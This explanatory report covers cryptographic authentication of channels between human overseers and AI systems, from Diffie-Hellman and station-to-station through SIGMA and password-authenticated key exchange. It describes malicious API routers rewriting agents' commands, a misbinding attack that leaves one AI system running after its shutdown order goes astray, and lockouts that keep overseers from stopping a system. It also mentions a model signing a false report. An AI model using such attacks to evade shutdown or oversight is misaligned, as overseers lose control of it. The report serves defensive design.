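# Authenticating a channel between human overseers and an AI system when people cannot check long keys

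## Keys, impostors and what a person can check

In cryptography, authentication means establishing who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Encryption keeps a message secret, and two parties can have either one without the other. The difference matters for the oversight of AI systems because people often supervise them from a distance. An overseer, meaning a person with authority to instruct, question, approve or stop an AI system, might work at a laptop connected by a network to the data centre where the system runs. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker controls such a network completely and can read, delay, drop, replay, redirect or rewrite whatever crosses it.

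The overseer wants to give instructions that nobody else can forge and to receive reports that nobody has changed. Software can do nearly all of this. The overseer's laptop holds the overseer's cryptographic keys, and a program in the data centre holds the AI model's. Each is an endpoint, meaning the device or program that holds one end's keys, as distinct from the person or model that uses it. The first introduction is difficult because somebody has to confirm that a key belongs to the party at the far end, and keys are too long for people to check well.

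### Agreeing on a key in public

Two parties who wanted to encrypt their messages once had to share a secret key in advance, usually by courier or registered mail. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) showed how two parties could create a secret key over a public channel. Their method raises a number to a power and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

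Suppose both endpoints use the prime p = 23 and the base g = 5, which anyone may know. The laptop picks a private value, 6, and computes 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. It sends the 8. The AI system's endpoint picks 15 as its private value and sends back 19, the remainder of 5¹⁵. The laptop raises 19 to its private power, 6, and gets a remainder of 2. The other endpoint raises 8 to the power 15 and also gets a remainder of 2. The results match because both equal the remainder of 5 to the power 6 × 15. The number 2 is their shared key, which neither endpoint sent over the network.

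Someone who only listens has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. To get the key, she would try to find one of the private values by working out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is called the discrete logarithm problem. With a prime of 23, she can try all 22 possibilities by hand. For a 200-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman estimated that an honest user needs at most 400 multiplications and a listener about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or roughly 10³⁰. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to compute these logarithms, and the usual advice today is to use a prime of at least 2,048 bits. Diffie and Hellman saw no way for a listener to learn the key without solving the logarithm problem, but they had no proof that she must.

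### The attacker in the middle

None of this protects against an attacker who can replace messages as well as read them. Suppose she chooses 3 as her private value. Her public value is then 10, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 23. She intercepts the 8 and the 19 and sends 10 to both sides instead.

| | Private value | Public value sent | Public value received | Resulting key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
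| Overseer's laptop | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| AI system's endpoint | 15 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Attacker | 3 | 10 | 8 and 19 | 6 and 5 |

The laptop computes 10⁶ and gets 6, which equals its private value only by coincidence because the numbers are small. The AI system's endpoint computes 10¹⁵ and gets 5. The attacker can compute both keys, since 8³ leaves 6 and 19³ leaves 5. In this man-in-the-middle attack, she runs a separate key exchange with each side and relays messages between them. If the overseer orders a pause, she decrypts the order with key 6, reads it, can change it, and encrypts the result with key 5. Messages decrypt properly at both ends, so neither endpoint can detect the attack. She has to be present from the first message and keep relaying. If she stops, the laptop still encrypts with 6 while the other side tries to decrypt with 5, and the failed decryption exposes the attack.

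Diffie and Hellman saw that the exchange was not enough on its own, so their design had users place their public values in a public file with their names and addresses. The file did not have to be secret, but they wrote that protecting it from unauthorised changes was crucial. A user who appeared in person once, to register a value, could then prove his identity many times. The design still relied on a trustworthy channel, but that channel now had to protect a public value from being altered instead of keeping a secret hidden.

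AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools in a loop, already face a similar attack. Many of them reach their model through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers under one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so the whole conversation passes through it in readable form. The agent cannot tell the model's reply from a substitute. A dishonest router can change the name of a software package in an install command, and a coding agent will then install the attacker's package with the developer's permissions.

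Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for this behaviour in 28 paid routers and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 injected malicious code, and 17 touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The sample came from online marketplaces and giveaway lists, so it is a poor guide to how common such routers are, but it shows that people exploit the position. Unlike in the textbook attack, the client chose the router and connected to it on purpose. A check of the router's key would succeed because the key does belong to the router.

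### Hashes, fingerprints and the length problem

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. A fingerprint is the hash of a public key, displayed so that a person can compare it with a copy from another source, such as a business card.

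A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the overseer's laptop signs "stop job 7" and someone changes the message to "stop job 8", the signature fails the check. Diffie and Hellman were thinking of commerce, where a stockbroker might forge a client's order or a client might disown a real order that lost money.

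A commitment fixes a choice without revealing it, much as a sealed envelope does. To commit to a number, a program can hash it together with a long random string, publish the hash, and reveal the number and the string later so that others can recompute the hash. Without the random string, anyone could discover a six-digit number early by hashing all million possibilities and seeing which one matched.

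Entropy measures, in bits, how hard a secret is to guess. A secret with 2ᵏ equally likely values has k bits of entropy. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, while a date of birth from the past century has about 36,500, or about 15 bits. Whether 20 bits is enough depends on how the attacker can guess. In offline guessing, the attacker tests candidates against recorded data, without limit and without contacting anyone. An ordinary computer can run a million simple tests in a second or so. In online guessing, the attacker must run the protocol with the honest side for each guess. The honest side can count these attempts, and if it stops after three, the attacker has a three-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit code.

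Fingerprints are long because an attacker can search offline for a key whose fingerprint matches. If the overseer compared only the first 20 bits, the attacker could generate key pairs on her own machines until one matched, which would take about a million tries, and then use that key in a man-in-the-middle attack. Vaudenay, in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (2005), puts the minimum at 160 bits for a plain hash that must resist collisions, meaning two inputs with the same output. He also mentions a design that needs only 80 bits, which is still a lot to read over the telephone.

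OpenPGP, a format for encrypted email and files, has fingerprints of two lengths. RFC Editor's *RFC 9580*, the format's standard since 2024, contains a sample of each. Here they are with a six-digit code underneath:

```
C959 BDBA FA32 A2F8 9A15 3B67 8CFD E121 9796 5A9A

CB186C4F0609A697E4D52DFA6C722B0C1F1E27C18A56708F6525EC27BAD9ACC9

482 913
```

| | Bits | Hexadecimal digits | Decimal digits | Short English words |
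|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older OpenPGP fingerprint | 160 | 40 | 49 | 16 |
| Newer OpenPGP fingerprint | 256 | 64 | 78 | about 26 |
| Six-digit code | about 20 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The count of 16 words comes from Vaudenay and assumes a standard list of short words. The other two entries in that column apply the same rate. The OpenPGP standard calls the result "dubious" when a person compares fingerprints, because there is little evidence that most people can compare such strings precisely. It advises software makers to let machines transfer and compare fingerprints, and to promote manual comparison only when there is no alternative. The standard acknowledges that moving from 160 to 256 bits made comparison harder for people.

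### Four ways to use a second channel

Every defence against a man-in-the-middle attack needs something that the attacker on the network could not have supplied. Often it arrives through an out-of-band channel, a second path such as a voice call or a screen in the same room, which carries little data but is harder to forge. Vaudenay classified the defences by whether this second path is secret as well as authentic, and by whether it carries long or short messages.

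| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and authentic | Symmetric-key cryptography | Password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) |
| Authentic only | Public-key cryptography | Short authentication string (SAS) |

"Authentic" here means only that an attacker cannot invent or change messages. She may still overhear, delay, suppress or replay them. In Vaudenay's examples, a friend reads a code into your voicemail and you recognise the voice, or a traveller in an airport lounge reads a message off a printer's display and types it into a laptop. The traveller can see which machine the code came from, but an overseer whose AI system runs in a distant data centre has no display to look at.

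In symmetric-key cryptography, both ends receive the same long key in advance, for example by courier, and nobody else may see it. Delivering the keys is difficult, and many are needed because every pair of users must have its own. Diffie and Hellman gave the number as (n² − n)/2 for n users, or 499,500 keys for a thousand users.

With public-key cryptography, the AI system's fingerprint doesn't need to be secret, so the overseer can hear it over an open telephone line even if an attacker is listening. But the fingerprint is a long string, with all the problems of comparison just described. A third party can spare people this task. On the web, a certificate authority signs statements that tie keys to site names. The browser needs an authentic copy of the authority's own long key, which normally comes with the software.

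A password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) turns a short secret that both ends know into a strong key, and limits an attacker to guessing online. Vaudenay credits the idea to Bellovin and Merritt, whose protocol dates from 1992. Somebody has to get the password to both ends privately, and both have to keep it secret. If one end is a program on a rented server, the password is no safer than the server.

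Vaudenay's conference slides start from the conventional courier, who carries a long secret key. Relaxing the secrecy leads to public keys, and shortening the key leads to passwords. The slides present the combination, a short code that need not be secret, as "the missing stone". This code is the short authenticated string (SAS). Both ends derive it from the key exchange itself, and a person compares the two results or carries one across. In the slides, about 20 bits suffice, because a commitment made early in the exchange stops an attacker from searching for keys that produce a matching code. Earlier designs had come close. One of them, MANA I, used codes of 16 to 20 bits but needed a stronger second channel, on which the attacker could not hold back a message while searching.

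The overseer can use a PAKE if the two ends can share a small secret beforehand. Otherwise, an SAS will work if the overseer can get six digits from the far end over a second channel on which the attacker cannot forge messages.

### Four questions inside one word

Each of these methods, when it works, gives an endpoint good reason to believe that a particular party holds the key at the other end. People then call the connection authenticated, and they tend to read too much into the word. Suppose the overseer receives this message over such a connection: "The backup is complete, so I am deleting the old copies." She might want to know who holds the key that protected the message, which system is using that key, whether the statement is true, and whether the sender is allowed to delete anything. Cryptography helps only with the first question, by showing that the message came unaltered from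 a holder of the key she checked. Even then, she has to assume that nobody has stolen or copied the key.

The runtime, which is the software and hardware that run a model, feed it text, hold its keys and carry out its tool calls, determines which system uses a key. An operator could replace the model and keep the key, and every signature would still verify. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software is running on it, makes such a swap easier to detect, but the overseer then has to trust the hardware and its maker. Xie and colleagues also note that attestation identifies code without showing that it is benign.

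A valid signature does not show that a statement is true, because a mistake or a lie about the backup can be signed as validly as an accurate report. Xie and colleagues built a router whose operator can neither read nor alter what passes through it, and it blocked all the router attacks they tested. They assumed that the provider and the model were honest, and did not cover a model that issues a harmful tool call on its own. Their router would deliver that call to the agent unchanged.

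The organisation's rules determine who may order what. In Diffie and Hellman's example, a client's signature proves that he placed the order, and the brokerage decides whether his account allows it. Similarly, a valid signature on an instruction to the AI system, such as "delete the old copies", identifies the key that signed it. The system, or the software around it, still needs a record of what the holder of that key may order. An overseer may have authority to question the system but not to make it delete data.

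## The station-to-station protocol and the long key it takes for granted

In 1992 Diffie, Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener published the station-to-station protocol (STS), which adds digital signatures to the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had devised. An attacker who swaps the public values now has to forge a signature as well. The key exchanges that protect much of today's internet traffic descend from this design. STS works only if each side can verify the other's signature, so each must already have an authentic copy of the other's long public key.

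### Three messages

Each endpoint has a long-term signing key, which it may use for years, and a certificate that ties its public key to its name. It also picks a fresh private value for every session. The table follows the version of the protocol in van Oorschot's textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021), with the small numbers from the earlier example (prime 23, base 5).

| Message | Sender | Sent openly | Encrypted under the new key |
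|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseer's laptop | 8 | |
| 2 | AI system's endpoint | 19 | Its certificate and its signature on "19, 8" |
| 3 | Overseer's laptop | | Its certificate and its signature on "8, 19" |

When the 8 arrives, the AI system's endpoint can compute the shared key, 2. It sends its own 19 unencrypted because the laptop needs that number to compute the key and decrypt the rest of the message. The laptop then checks the certificate and checks that the signature is valid and covers the 19 it received and the 8 it sent, in that order. The endpoint uses the third message to make the same checks on the laptop.

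An attacker who sends 10 to both sides, as before, now fails. The endpoint signs "19, 10", while the laptop accepts only a signature on "10, 8". The attacker shares a key with each side, so she can decrypt the signature and encrypt it again, but she cannot change the numbers it covers.

In *Desired Features and Design Methodologies of Secure Authenticated Key Exchange Protocols*, Wang (2004) shows what each part of the protocol does by removing the parts one at a time. If the signatures cover text unrelated to the exchanged numbers, an attacker can relay them between the two sides, and the man-in-the-middle attack works again. If each side signs only its own number, nothing ties the signature to the current session. Krawczyk points out in *SIGMA* (2003) that an attacker who learns the private value from a single old session could then replay that session's number and signature and pose as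 the signer from then on. Wang found no general attack in the literature when each side signs only the other's number, but each party would then be signing whatever a stranger sent it.

The order in which each side signs the numbers also matters. If both sides signed "19, 8", the attacker could send the endpoint's own encrypted signature back to it as the third message, and the endpoint would conclude that it was talking to another instance of itself. Wang doubts that an attacker could gain much from this. That conclusion would be more plausible for an AI system that runs as many copies with one signing key.

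### What the two sides get

When the protocol works, each side gets evidence of the other's identity, which is called mutual authentication. Ordinary web connections usually authenticate only the server, and the user proves who she is afterwards with a password. An overseer needs authentication in both directions, because the AI system has to verify whose orders it is receiving.

The protocol also provides key confirmation, which is evidence that the other side has computed the same key. The laptop gets this evidence in message 2, when it decrypts the encrypted part with key 2 and finds a readable signature. The evidence applies only to the moment it was produced, as Blake-Wilson and Menezes (1999) note in *Authenticated Diffie–Hellman Key Agreement Protocols*, and the other side could lose the key a second later.

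Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the long-term keys cannot work out the session keys of earlier sessions. Suppose a thief copies the AI system's signing key from a server in December and has recordings of November's encrypted traffic. She can't read the recordings as long as both endpoints chose fresh private values for each session and erased them afterwards. From December on she can pose as the AI system, but she can't forge the overseer's orders to it without the overseer's signing key. However, someone who can copy keys from a server may well be able to tamper with the server too.

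### One key, two beliefs about who holds it

An endpoint can have a secret key that no attacker knows and still associate the key with the wrong party. Krawczyk calls this an identity misbinding attack; other authors call it an unknown key-share attack. The attack is easiest to see in a version of the protocol without the encryption.

Suppose Eve is a contractor with her own account on the AI system and her own certified signing key. She lets the first two messages pass, then holds back the overseer's third message and sends her own, with her certificate and her signature on "8, 19". Both numbers crossed the network unencrypted, so anyone can sign them.

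| | Session key | Believes it shares the key with |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's laptop | 2 | The AI system |
| AI system's endpoint | 2 | Eve |
| Eve | Does not know it | |

Eve cannot read or alter anything that follows, but the attack can still cause harm. In an example from the protocol's inventors, a customer sends money to a bank over the connection, and the bank credits it to Eve. Similarly, an overseer might upload confidential test results to an AI system and ask it to save them in "my folder". The system would save them in Eve's folder, where she could collect them later. Or the overseer might order the system to stop a job. The software would look up Eve's permissions, find that she may not stop jobs, and refuse. To the overseer, this would look like an AI system disobeying a valid order.

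The attack also works in the other direction, and for oversight that case seems worse to me than a misdirected file.

Suppose Eve runs a second AI system that the overseer also supervises, and the overseer connects to it to shut it down. Eve forwards the laptop's 8 to the first AI system and replaces the certificate and signature in the reply with her own before passing it to the laptop. The laptop treats the key as shared with Eve's system, but the first system holds it. The first system therefore receives the order "stop", correctly authenticated as the overseer's, and it stops and truthfully reports that it has. The overseer records Eve's system as stopped, although Eve's system is still running.

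*Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) distinguishes two uses of authentication, which helps to sort these cases. One is to establish whose authority is behind a request, such as a request to a file server to delete a file. The other is to establish who deserves credit for a message, such as a contest entry. In the bank example, Eve takes credit for someone else's message but gains none of that person's authority. In the shutdown example, the first system is right about whose authority is behind the order and wrong only in taking the order as meant for itself. Abadi recommends writing the sender's name into any message where the sender's name matters. By the same reasoning, an order to stop should name the system that is to stop.

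### Why encrypting the signatures was not enough

The encryption in STS was meant to prevent misbinding. Eve does not know key 2, so she cannot encrypt her own signature under it. Krawczyk shows that misbinding is still possible when people can register a public key without proving that they hold the matching private key. Eve registers the laptop's public key under her own name. The laptop's signature, still encrypted and unchanged, then verifies as hers, and she only has to replace the certificate. This is easy in Krawczyk's account of the protocol, where the certificate is not encrypted. Encrypting it as well, as van Oorschot does, may not prevent this, because some ciphers combine the text with a random-looking pad bit by bit. With such a cipher, anyone who knows the name at a given place in the text can change it to another without knowing the key.

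A careful certificate authority makes applicants prove that they hold the private key. In 1999 Blake-Wilson and Menezes published an attack that gets past this check too. Its target was a variant of STS that replaces the encryption with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute for a given text. In this variant the signatures travel openly, with a MAC beside them. Krawczyk and the patent text *Method for preventing key share attacks* (2001) describe the steps:

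1. Eve holds back the laptop's last message and reads the signature in it.
2. She constructs a new key pair of her own under which that same signature is valid for the same two numbers. With RSA, a common signature scheme, she can do this by choosing primes that make discrete logarithms easy and solving for the exponent she needs.
3. She has the new key certified, honestly proving that she holds the private half.
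4. She forwards the message with her new certificate in place of the laptop's. The signature and the MAC both pass.

She has to obtain the certificate while the endpoint is still waiting. According to the patent text, this is plausible where delays are normal and the authority works online. Krawczyk calls the attack's practicality debatable, and an authority could block the version above by not letting applicants choose the RSA exponent. He argues that because the attack breaks none of the standard ingredients, no proof that relies only on them could show the variant to be secure.

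One repair, used in a protocol standardised by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has each side sign its intended partner's name along with the two numbers. If the endpoint's intended partner is Eve, it signs "Eve", and the laptop rejects the message. Signing one's own name instead does not help, because Eve would sign hers. Krawczyk cites a security proof for the ISO design. Blake-Wilson and Menezes repaired the MAC variant by adding names to the signatures, but *Remarks on the unknown key share attacks* (Baek and Kim, 2000) describes a new attack of this kind on the repaired version. According to Wang, the attack needs RSA or ElGamal signatures, and it led Baek and Kim to suggest that the usual definition of a secure signature may be too weak.

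Krawczyk's own repair is SIGMA, short for "sign and MAC". Each side signs the two numbers, and also sends a MAC of its own name, computed with a key derived from the shared secret:

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseer's laptop | 8 |
| 2 | AI system's endpoint | 19, its name, its signature on "8, 19", a MAC of its name |
| 3 | Overseer's laptop | Its name, its signature on "19, 8", a MAC of its name |

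To pass as the laptop's replacement, Eve would need a MAC of "Eve" under a key that only the laptop and the endpoint can compute, and neither will produce one. She would need this MAC even if she found a key under which the laptop's signature verifies as hers. The MAC key is different from the session key that protects later messages, so the exchange reveals nothing about the session key.

SIGMA also lets each side prove its identity without first knowing the other's, so the two sides can encrypt their names. In one version, an attacker who interferes with the exchange cannot learn who started it, so an overseer could connect without revealing her identity to the network. The Internet Key Exchange protocol, which sets up many virtual private networks, has used SIGMA since its first version in 1999. TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, follows the same pattern.

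### The key that has to be there already

SIGMA makes both sides agree on the names, but somebody still has to connect the names to the right keys. The description of the basic protocol in the 1992 paper, which Collins (1993), in *Re: Improved DH system*, copied out for a mailing list, assumes that each party knows the other's authentic public key. Krawczyk's security model likewise assumes a trusted authority or some other trusted way of tying identities to keys. For an overseer, the consequence follows in four steps:

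1. The guarantees hold only if each endpoint already has the other's authentic public key, or the key of somebody who vouches for it.
2. That key has to arrive by a path on which the attacker cannot replace it.
3. The key is long, and so is its fingerprint.
4. People are bad at carrying or comparing strings of that length.

If a person has to carry the long key, the protocol moves the difficulty to the first contact. This helps, because an overseer who connects a thousand times is vulnerable only the first time, and an attacker who misses that contact is shut out. But if Eve gives each side a false key during the first contact, she can run a session with each of them every day afterwards, and every signature will verify.

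The weak point in the argument is the condition it depends on. Several methods try to remove the person from the process, but each requires the overseer to trust somebody else.

With certificates, an authority checks identities so that the overseer doesn't have to. The overseer trusts the authority to verify who is requesting each certificate, and trusts whoever chose the authority, which on the web is the browser's maker. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves certificates for Google's domains, and browsers accepted them until browser makers stopped trusting the company. A web certificate also names a domain rather than a particular AI system, and the domain may belong to a cloud provider that runs thousands of models behind it. To certify particular overseers and AI systems, an organisation would probably run its own authority, whose administrator could then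 issue a certificate for a fake overseer at any time.

**Trust on first use** means accepting whatever key appears at the first connection and remembering it. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, works this way by default. It shows the fingerprint of an unknown server, asks whether to continue, stores the key, and warns the user if the key later changes. The overseer has to trust that no attacker is on the network during the first connection. This gives reasonable protection against an attacker who arrives later, but none against one who controls the network from the start. Operators also often move AI systems or rebuild their servers. If each rebuild produces a new key, the overseer sees the same warning that an attack would cause, and an overseer who has dismissed ten harmless warnings will probably dismiss the next.

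**Public key logs** make false keys visible. Certificate Transparency publishes web certificates in lists that log operators can only add to, and some messaging services keep similar logs of their users' keys. A short hash summarises the whole log, so altering an old entry would change the hash. If the laptop accepts only keys that appear in the log, Eve has to publish her false key where the AI system's operator can find it. The overseer must then trust that somebody is checking the log and that the log's operator shows everyone the same list. Outside observers can check that the lists match by comparing hashes. A false key can be detected only after it appears in the log, and a forged order to delete data might need only a few minutes, so the damage could be done before anyone notices.

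**Comparing fingerprints** needs no authority or log, but the overseer must again check a long string. Experiments described later in this report show how people cope with this task. The overseer has to trust her own patience and whoever supplies the other copy of the fingerprint. The AI system can't supply it in an ordinary chat message, because that message would cross the same network and Eve could replace the fingerprint with her own. A technician at the data centre could read it out over the telephone, but the overseer would then be trusting the technician and the telephone line.

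### Using a short code once

A much shorter code can do the same job if the endpoints use it to exchange their long keys. HomeKit, Apple's system for lamps, locks and other household devices, does this. As Apple describes it, the user types an eight-digit code supplied with the device into a phone. The phone and the device run Secure Remote Password, a password-authenticated key exchange, and use the resulting key to protect an exchange of long-term public keys. According to the code comments in *pair_setup.rs*, a file in the HomeKit software library hap_crypto, this exchange takes six messages, after which each side has the other's key. From then on, the phone and the device use station-to-station to set up every session.

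Typing an eight-digit code lets the software safely exchange two 256-bit long-term keys, 512 bits in total. The code has a hundred million possible values, or about 27 bits, so if the manufacturer chose it at random, an attacker who joins the pairing with a single guess has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being right. Later sessions use the long keys, so she no longer has a short secret to guess.

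The remaining links are well understood. Canetti and Krawczyk proved that combining a key exchange that meets their definition of security with standard encryption and authentication gives a secure channel, and Krawczyk reports a proof that SIGMA is secure in that framework. But this security depends on the initial pairing. If Eve read the code off the label and paired with the phone herself, every later session would authenticate her.

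An overseer could pair a laptop with an AI system's endpoint in the same way, entering a short code when the operator installs the system and leaving the rest to software. She would have to repeat the check whenever the endpoint got a new key, as she would with a HomeKit device, which generates a new key pair after a factory reset. An operator could avoid this by copying the old signing key to the new server, but two machines would then hold the same key, and the overseer could not use station-to-station to tell which had answered.

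## Building a strong key from a short shared secret

An eight-digit code can protect a HomeKit pairing because the phone and the device feed it into a password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE). Hashing the code into an encryption key would be simpler, but an attacker would then find the code in seconds.

### Why hashing the code fails

Suppose the overseer and the operator of the AI system agree by telephone on the code 482913. The overseer's laptop and the AI system's endpoint each hash the code with SHA-256 and use the 256-bit result as an encryption key. The laptop sends "stop job 7" encrypted under this key, and an attacker records the message. She tries to decrypt the recording with the hash of 000000 and gets gibberish, then tries 000001, 000002 and so on until 482913 produces readable English. The key is 256 bits long, but it can take only a million values, so this offline search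 takes about a second.

A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little. If each guess takes a second, a million guesses take 11.6 days on one processor and less than three hours on a hundred.

Adding a Diffie–Hellman exchange does not fix the design either. Suppose the two ends agree on a key, and each then sends a hash of that key and the code to prove that it knows the code. An eavesdropper can't test guesses at the code because she lacks the key. But a man-in-the-middle attacker shares a key with each side, so when the laptop sends its hash, she lacks only the code. She tries all million codes, finds the right one, and computes the hash that the other end expects before the connection times out.

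Both designs give the attacker something she can use to check guesses on her own machines, which a PAKE must never do.

### Encrypted key exchange

Bellovin and Merritt's 1992 protocol, encrypted key exchange, was the first solution. The two ends run a Diffie–Hellman exchange and use the code to encrypt the public values. A public value looks like a random number, so decrypting it with the wrong code gives another equally plausible number.

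In the earlier example, with prime 23 and base 5, the laptop's public value was 8 and the endpoint's was 19. Suppose both sides derive a shift of 9 from the code and add it to whatever they send, wrapping round from 22 to 1. The laptop then sends 17 and the endpoint sends 6. An attacker who guesses a shift of 4 gets 13 and 2, which are valid public values, as are the pairs from every other shift. To find out which pair is real, she would need the shared key, and to get it she would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem for each guess.

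The encryption must be chosen carefully. If the software wrote each value as five binary digits and let the shift wrap round at 32, ten of the 32 possible results, 0 and 23 to 31, could not be public values. An attacker could therefore discard any code that decrypted a message to one of them. Each recorded message would eliminate about 31% of the remaining wrong codes, and about 37 messages would reduce a million codes to one. Bellovin and Merritt knew of this danger, which cryptographers call a partition attack.

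### CPace, step by step

CPace, a more recent protocol, uses the code to choose the base of the Diffie–Hellman exchange and encrypts nothing. *CPace, a balanced composable PAKE* (Abdalla, Haase and Hesse, 2026) specifies it for elliptic curves, where discrete logarithms are harder to compute, so 256-bit numbers can replace much longer primes. The steps are the same with remainders after division by 23, if both sides use only bases whose powers produce the same eleven numbers: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18.

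1. Each side hashes the code together with a session identifier and the two parties' names, and turns the result into a base. Suppose the base is 3.
2. The laptop picks the private value 6 and sends 16, the remainder of 3⁶. The endpoint picks 4 and sends 12, the remainder of 3⁴.
3. The laptop raises 12 to the power 6 and the endpoint raises 16 to the power 4. Both get 9. Either side stops if it gets 1.
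4. Each side hashes the 9 with the session identifier and a transcript of both messages. The result is the session key.

A listener sees 16 and 12. She doesn't know the base, and the messages don't help her find it, because for every candidate base there are private values that would have produced them:

| Candidate base | Private values that give 16 and 12 | Result of step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the real one) | 6 and 4 | 9 |
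| 2 | 4 and 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 9 and 6 | 4 |

The two messages fit every code equally well, so no amount of computing power would let her narrow down the code from them alone. To test a code, she also needs something that depends on the key, such as encrypted traffic, and must be able to work out the entry in the last column for that code.

An attacker who takes part can test one code per run. Suppose she poses as the AI system and guesses that the base is 2. She picks the private value 7 and sends 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23. The laptop raises 13 to the power 6 and gets the remainder 6. She raises the laptop's 16 to the power 7 and gets the remainder 18. The keys differ, so she learns that base 2 was wrong.

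To test base 3 against the same run, she needs the power of 3 that leaves 13. With numbers this small, she can find by trial that it is 5. Then 16⁵ leaves 6, which matches the laptop's result and exposes the code. With a real curve, finding the power is the discrete logarithm problem again, and CPace's limit of one guess per run depends on that problem being hard.

The rule about stopping at 1 prevents a simple attack. If the attacker sent 1 as her public value, the laptop would compute 1 whatever its private value was, so she would know the result without knowing the code. Abdalla and colleagues require implementers to test that their software refuses such values.

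The hash includes the parties' names because a shared code does not identify who is using it. Without the names, if an overseer gives two AI systems the same code, an attacker can redirect a connection meant for one to the other, and the exchange will still succeed. This is another form of the misbinding problem in the station-to-station protocol. Abdalla and colleagues warn that a party might even share a key with another of its own sessions. They count a party's role as part of its name, since one computer may run both a client and a server.

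The four steps do not include key confirmation. The specification advises adding it by having each side send a MAC computed with the new key. Key confirmation also extends forward secrecy to sessions in which an attacker interfered.

### What the proofs promise

In 2000 Mihir Bellare, David Pointcheval and Phillip Rogaway gave a definition of security that takes guessing into account. Their attacker controls the network, may watch as many honest runs as she likes, and may learn the session keys of other runs. At the end she receives either the real key of a session she has attacked or a random string, and must tell which it is. Suppose both ends chose their secret uniformly from a set D with |D| members, and she took an active part in q runs. A protocol meets the definition if her advantage over a coin toss is at most about

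q / |D| + ε

where ε is negligible, meaning that it becomes tiny as the keys get longer. The word "about" allows for protocols in which one run can test two or three guesses instead of one. Runs that she only watches do not count towards q, so a year of recordings should give her no better chance than a minute of them.

The first term depends only on the length of the secret and the number of tries. No protocol can remove it, because anyone can guess a code and type it in. The second term covers everything else, including the chance of solving the discrete logarithm problem, and is negligible only while that problem stays hard.

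The bound q/|D| assumes a random secret. When people choose the secret themselves, the bound becomes the combined probability of the q most popular choices. If one overseer in a hundred picks 123456, the first guess succeeds with probability 1 in 100 instead of 1 in a million. If an overseer uses a date of birth from the past century, ten guesses succeed with probability about 1 in 3,650, and an attacker who knows that date needs only one guess. A machine should therefore generate the code.

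People also reuse passwords, choose similar ones for different systems, and mistype them. In 2005, Ran Canetti and four colleagues published a definition of security that covers these cases. It compares the real protocol with an imaginary trusted helper that receives a password from each end. The helper gives both ends the same random key if the passwords match, and unrelated keys if they don't. The attacker may submit one guess per session to the helper and gets nothing else. A protocol is secure if nobody can distinguish it from the helper, whatever passwords the users have and whatever other protocols are running at the same time. Cryptographers call this universal composability, because designers can then build the protocol into a larger system and reason as though the system used the helper.

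CPace has a proof of this kind. The original version needed a unique session identifier that both sides knew in advance. Two machines meeting for the first time do not have one. According to Abdalla and colleagues, a later proof covers CPace without this identifier, and the two sides can compute one from the transcript afterwards.

### Guessing arithmetic for one session and for ten thousand

If an endpoint accepts ten tries at a random six-digit code, an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. That seems acceptable for one overseer connecting to one AI system.

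Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 AI sessions and allows three tries in each, so the attacker can make 30,000 guesses in all. If every session has its own code, she fails in a given session with probability 0.999997, so her chance of guessing at least one code is 1 − 0.999997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3%. If all the sessions share one code, she can spread 30,000 different guesses across them, and her chance of guessing the code is also 3%.

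| | Chance of opening at least one session | Sessions opened on success | Average number opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | 2.96% | Nearly always 1 | 0.03 |
| One shared code | 3% | 10,000 | 300 |

The chance of a break-in is practically the same with shared or separate codes, but the average damage is 10,000 times greater with a shared code. The case for separate codes is therefore strong, even though a risk assessment would probably report the chance of a break-in first.

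A three percent chance of a correct guess is too high for either arrangement. To keep that chance below one in a million against 30,000 guesses, the code needs eleven random digits or four random words from a list of 2,048.

The calculation also assumes that the endpoints count correctly, which is harder than it looks:

- An attacker can read the other side's confirmation tag, see that her guess was wrong, and drop the connection. To the honest side this looks like a network fault. The endpoint must therefore count every run that starts and does not finish properly.
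- A man-in-the-middle attacker can test one code against the laptop and another against the AI system's endpoint. A limit of three at each end gives her six guesses.
- If an operator restores the endpoint from a backup, the counter may go back to zero. If the operator starts ten copies of it with the same code, and each copy keeps its own counter, the attacker gets thirty tries instead of three. The counter has to live somewhere that the copies share and that a restart does not reset.

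### Lockout as a weapon

Limiting the number of guesses lets an attacker lock out the overseer. If the limit is three, the attacker can send three wrong guesses in a fraction of a second, and the endpoint then refuses everyone until somebody resets it. This is a nuisance for an email account, but it could be serious for an overseer who needs to stop an AI system. The attacker may only want to keep the overseer out for an hour.

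An attacker who controls the network can cut the overseer off without triggering a lockout, but she has to keep blocking, and the overseer can try another network. An attacker can trigger a lockout with only a few messages from anywhere that can reach the endpoint, and the lockout continues after she has left.

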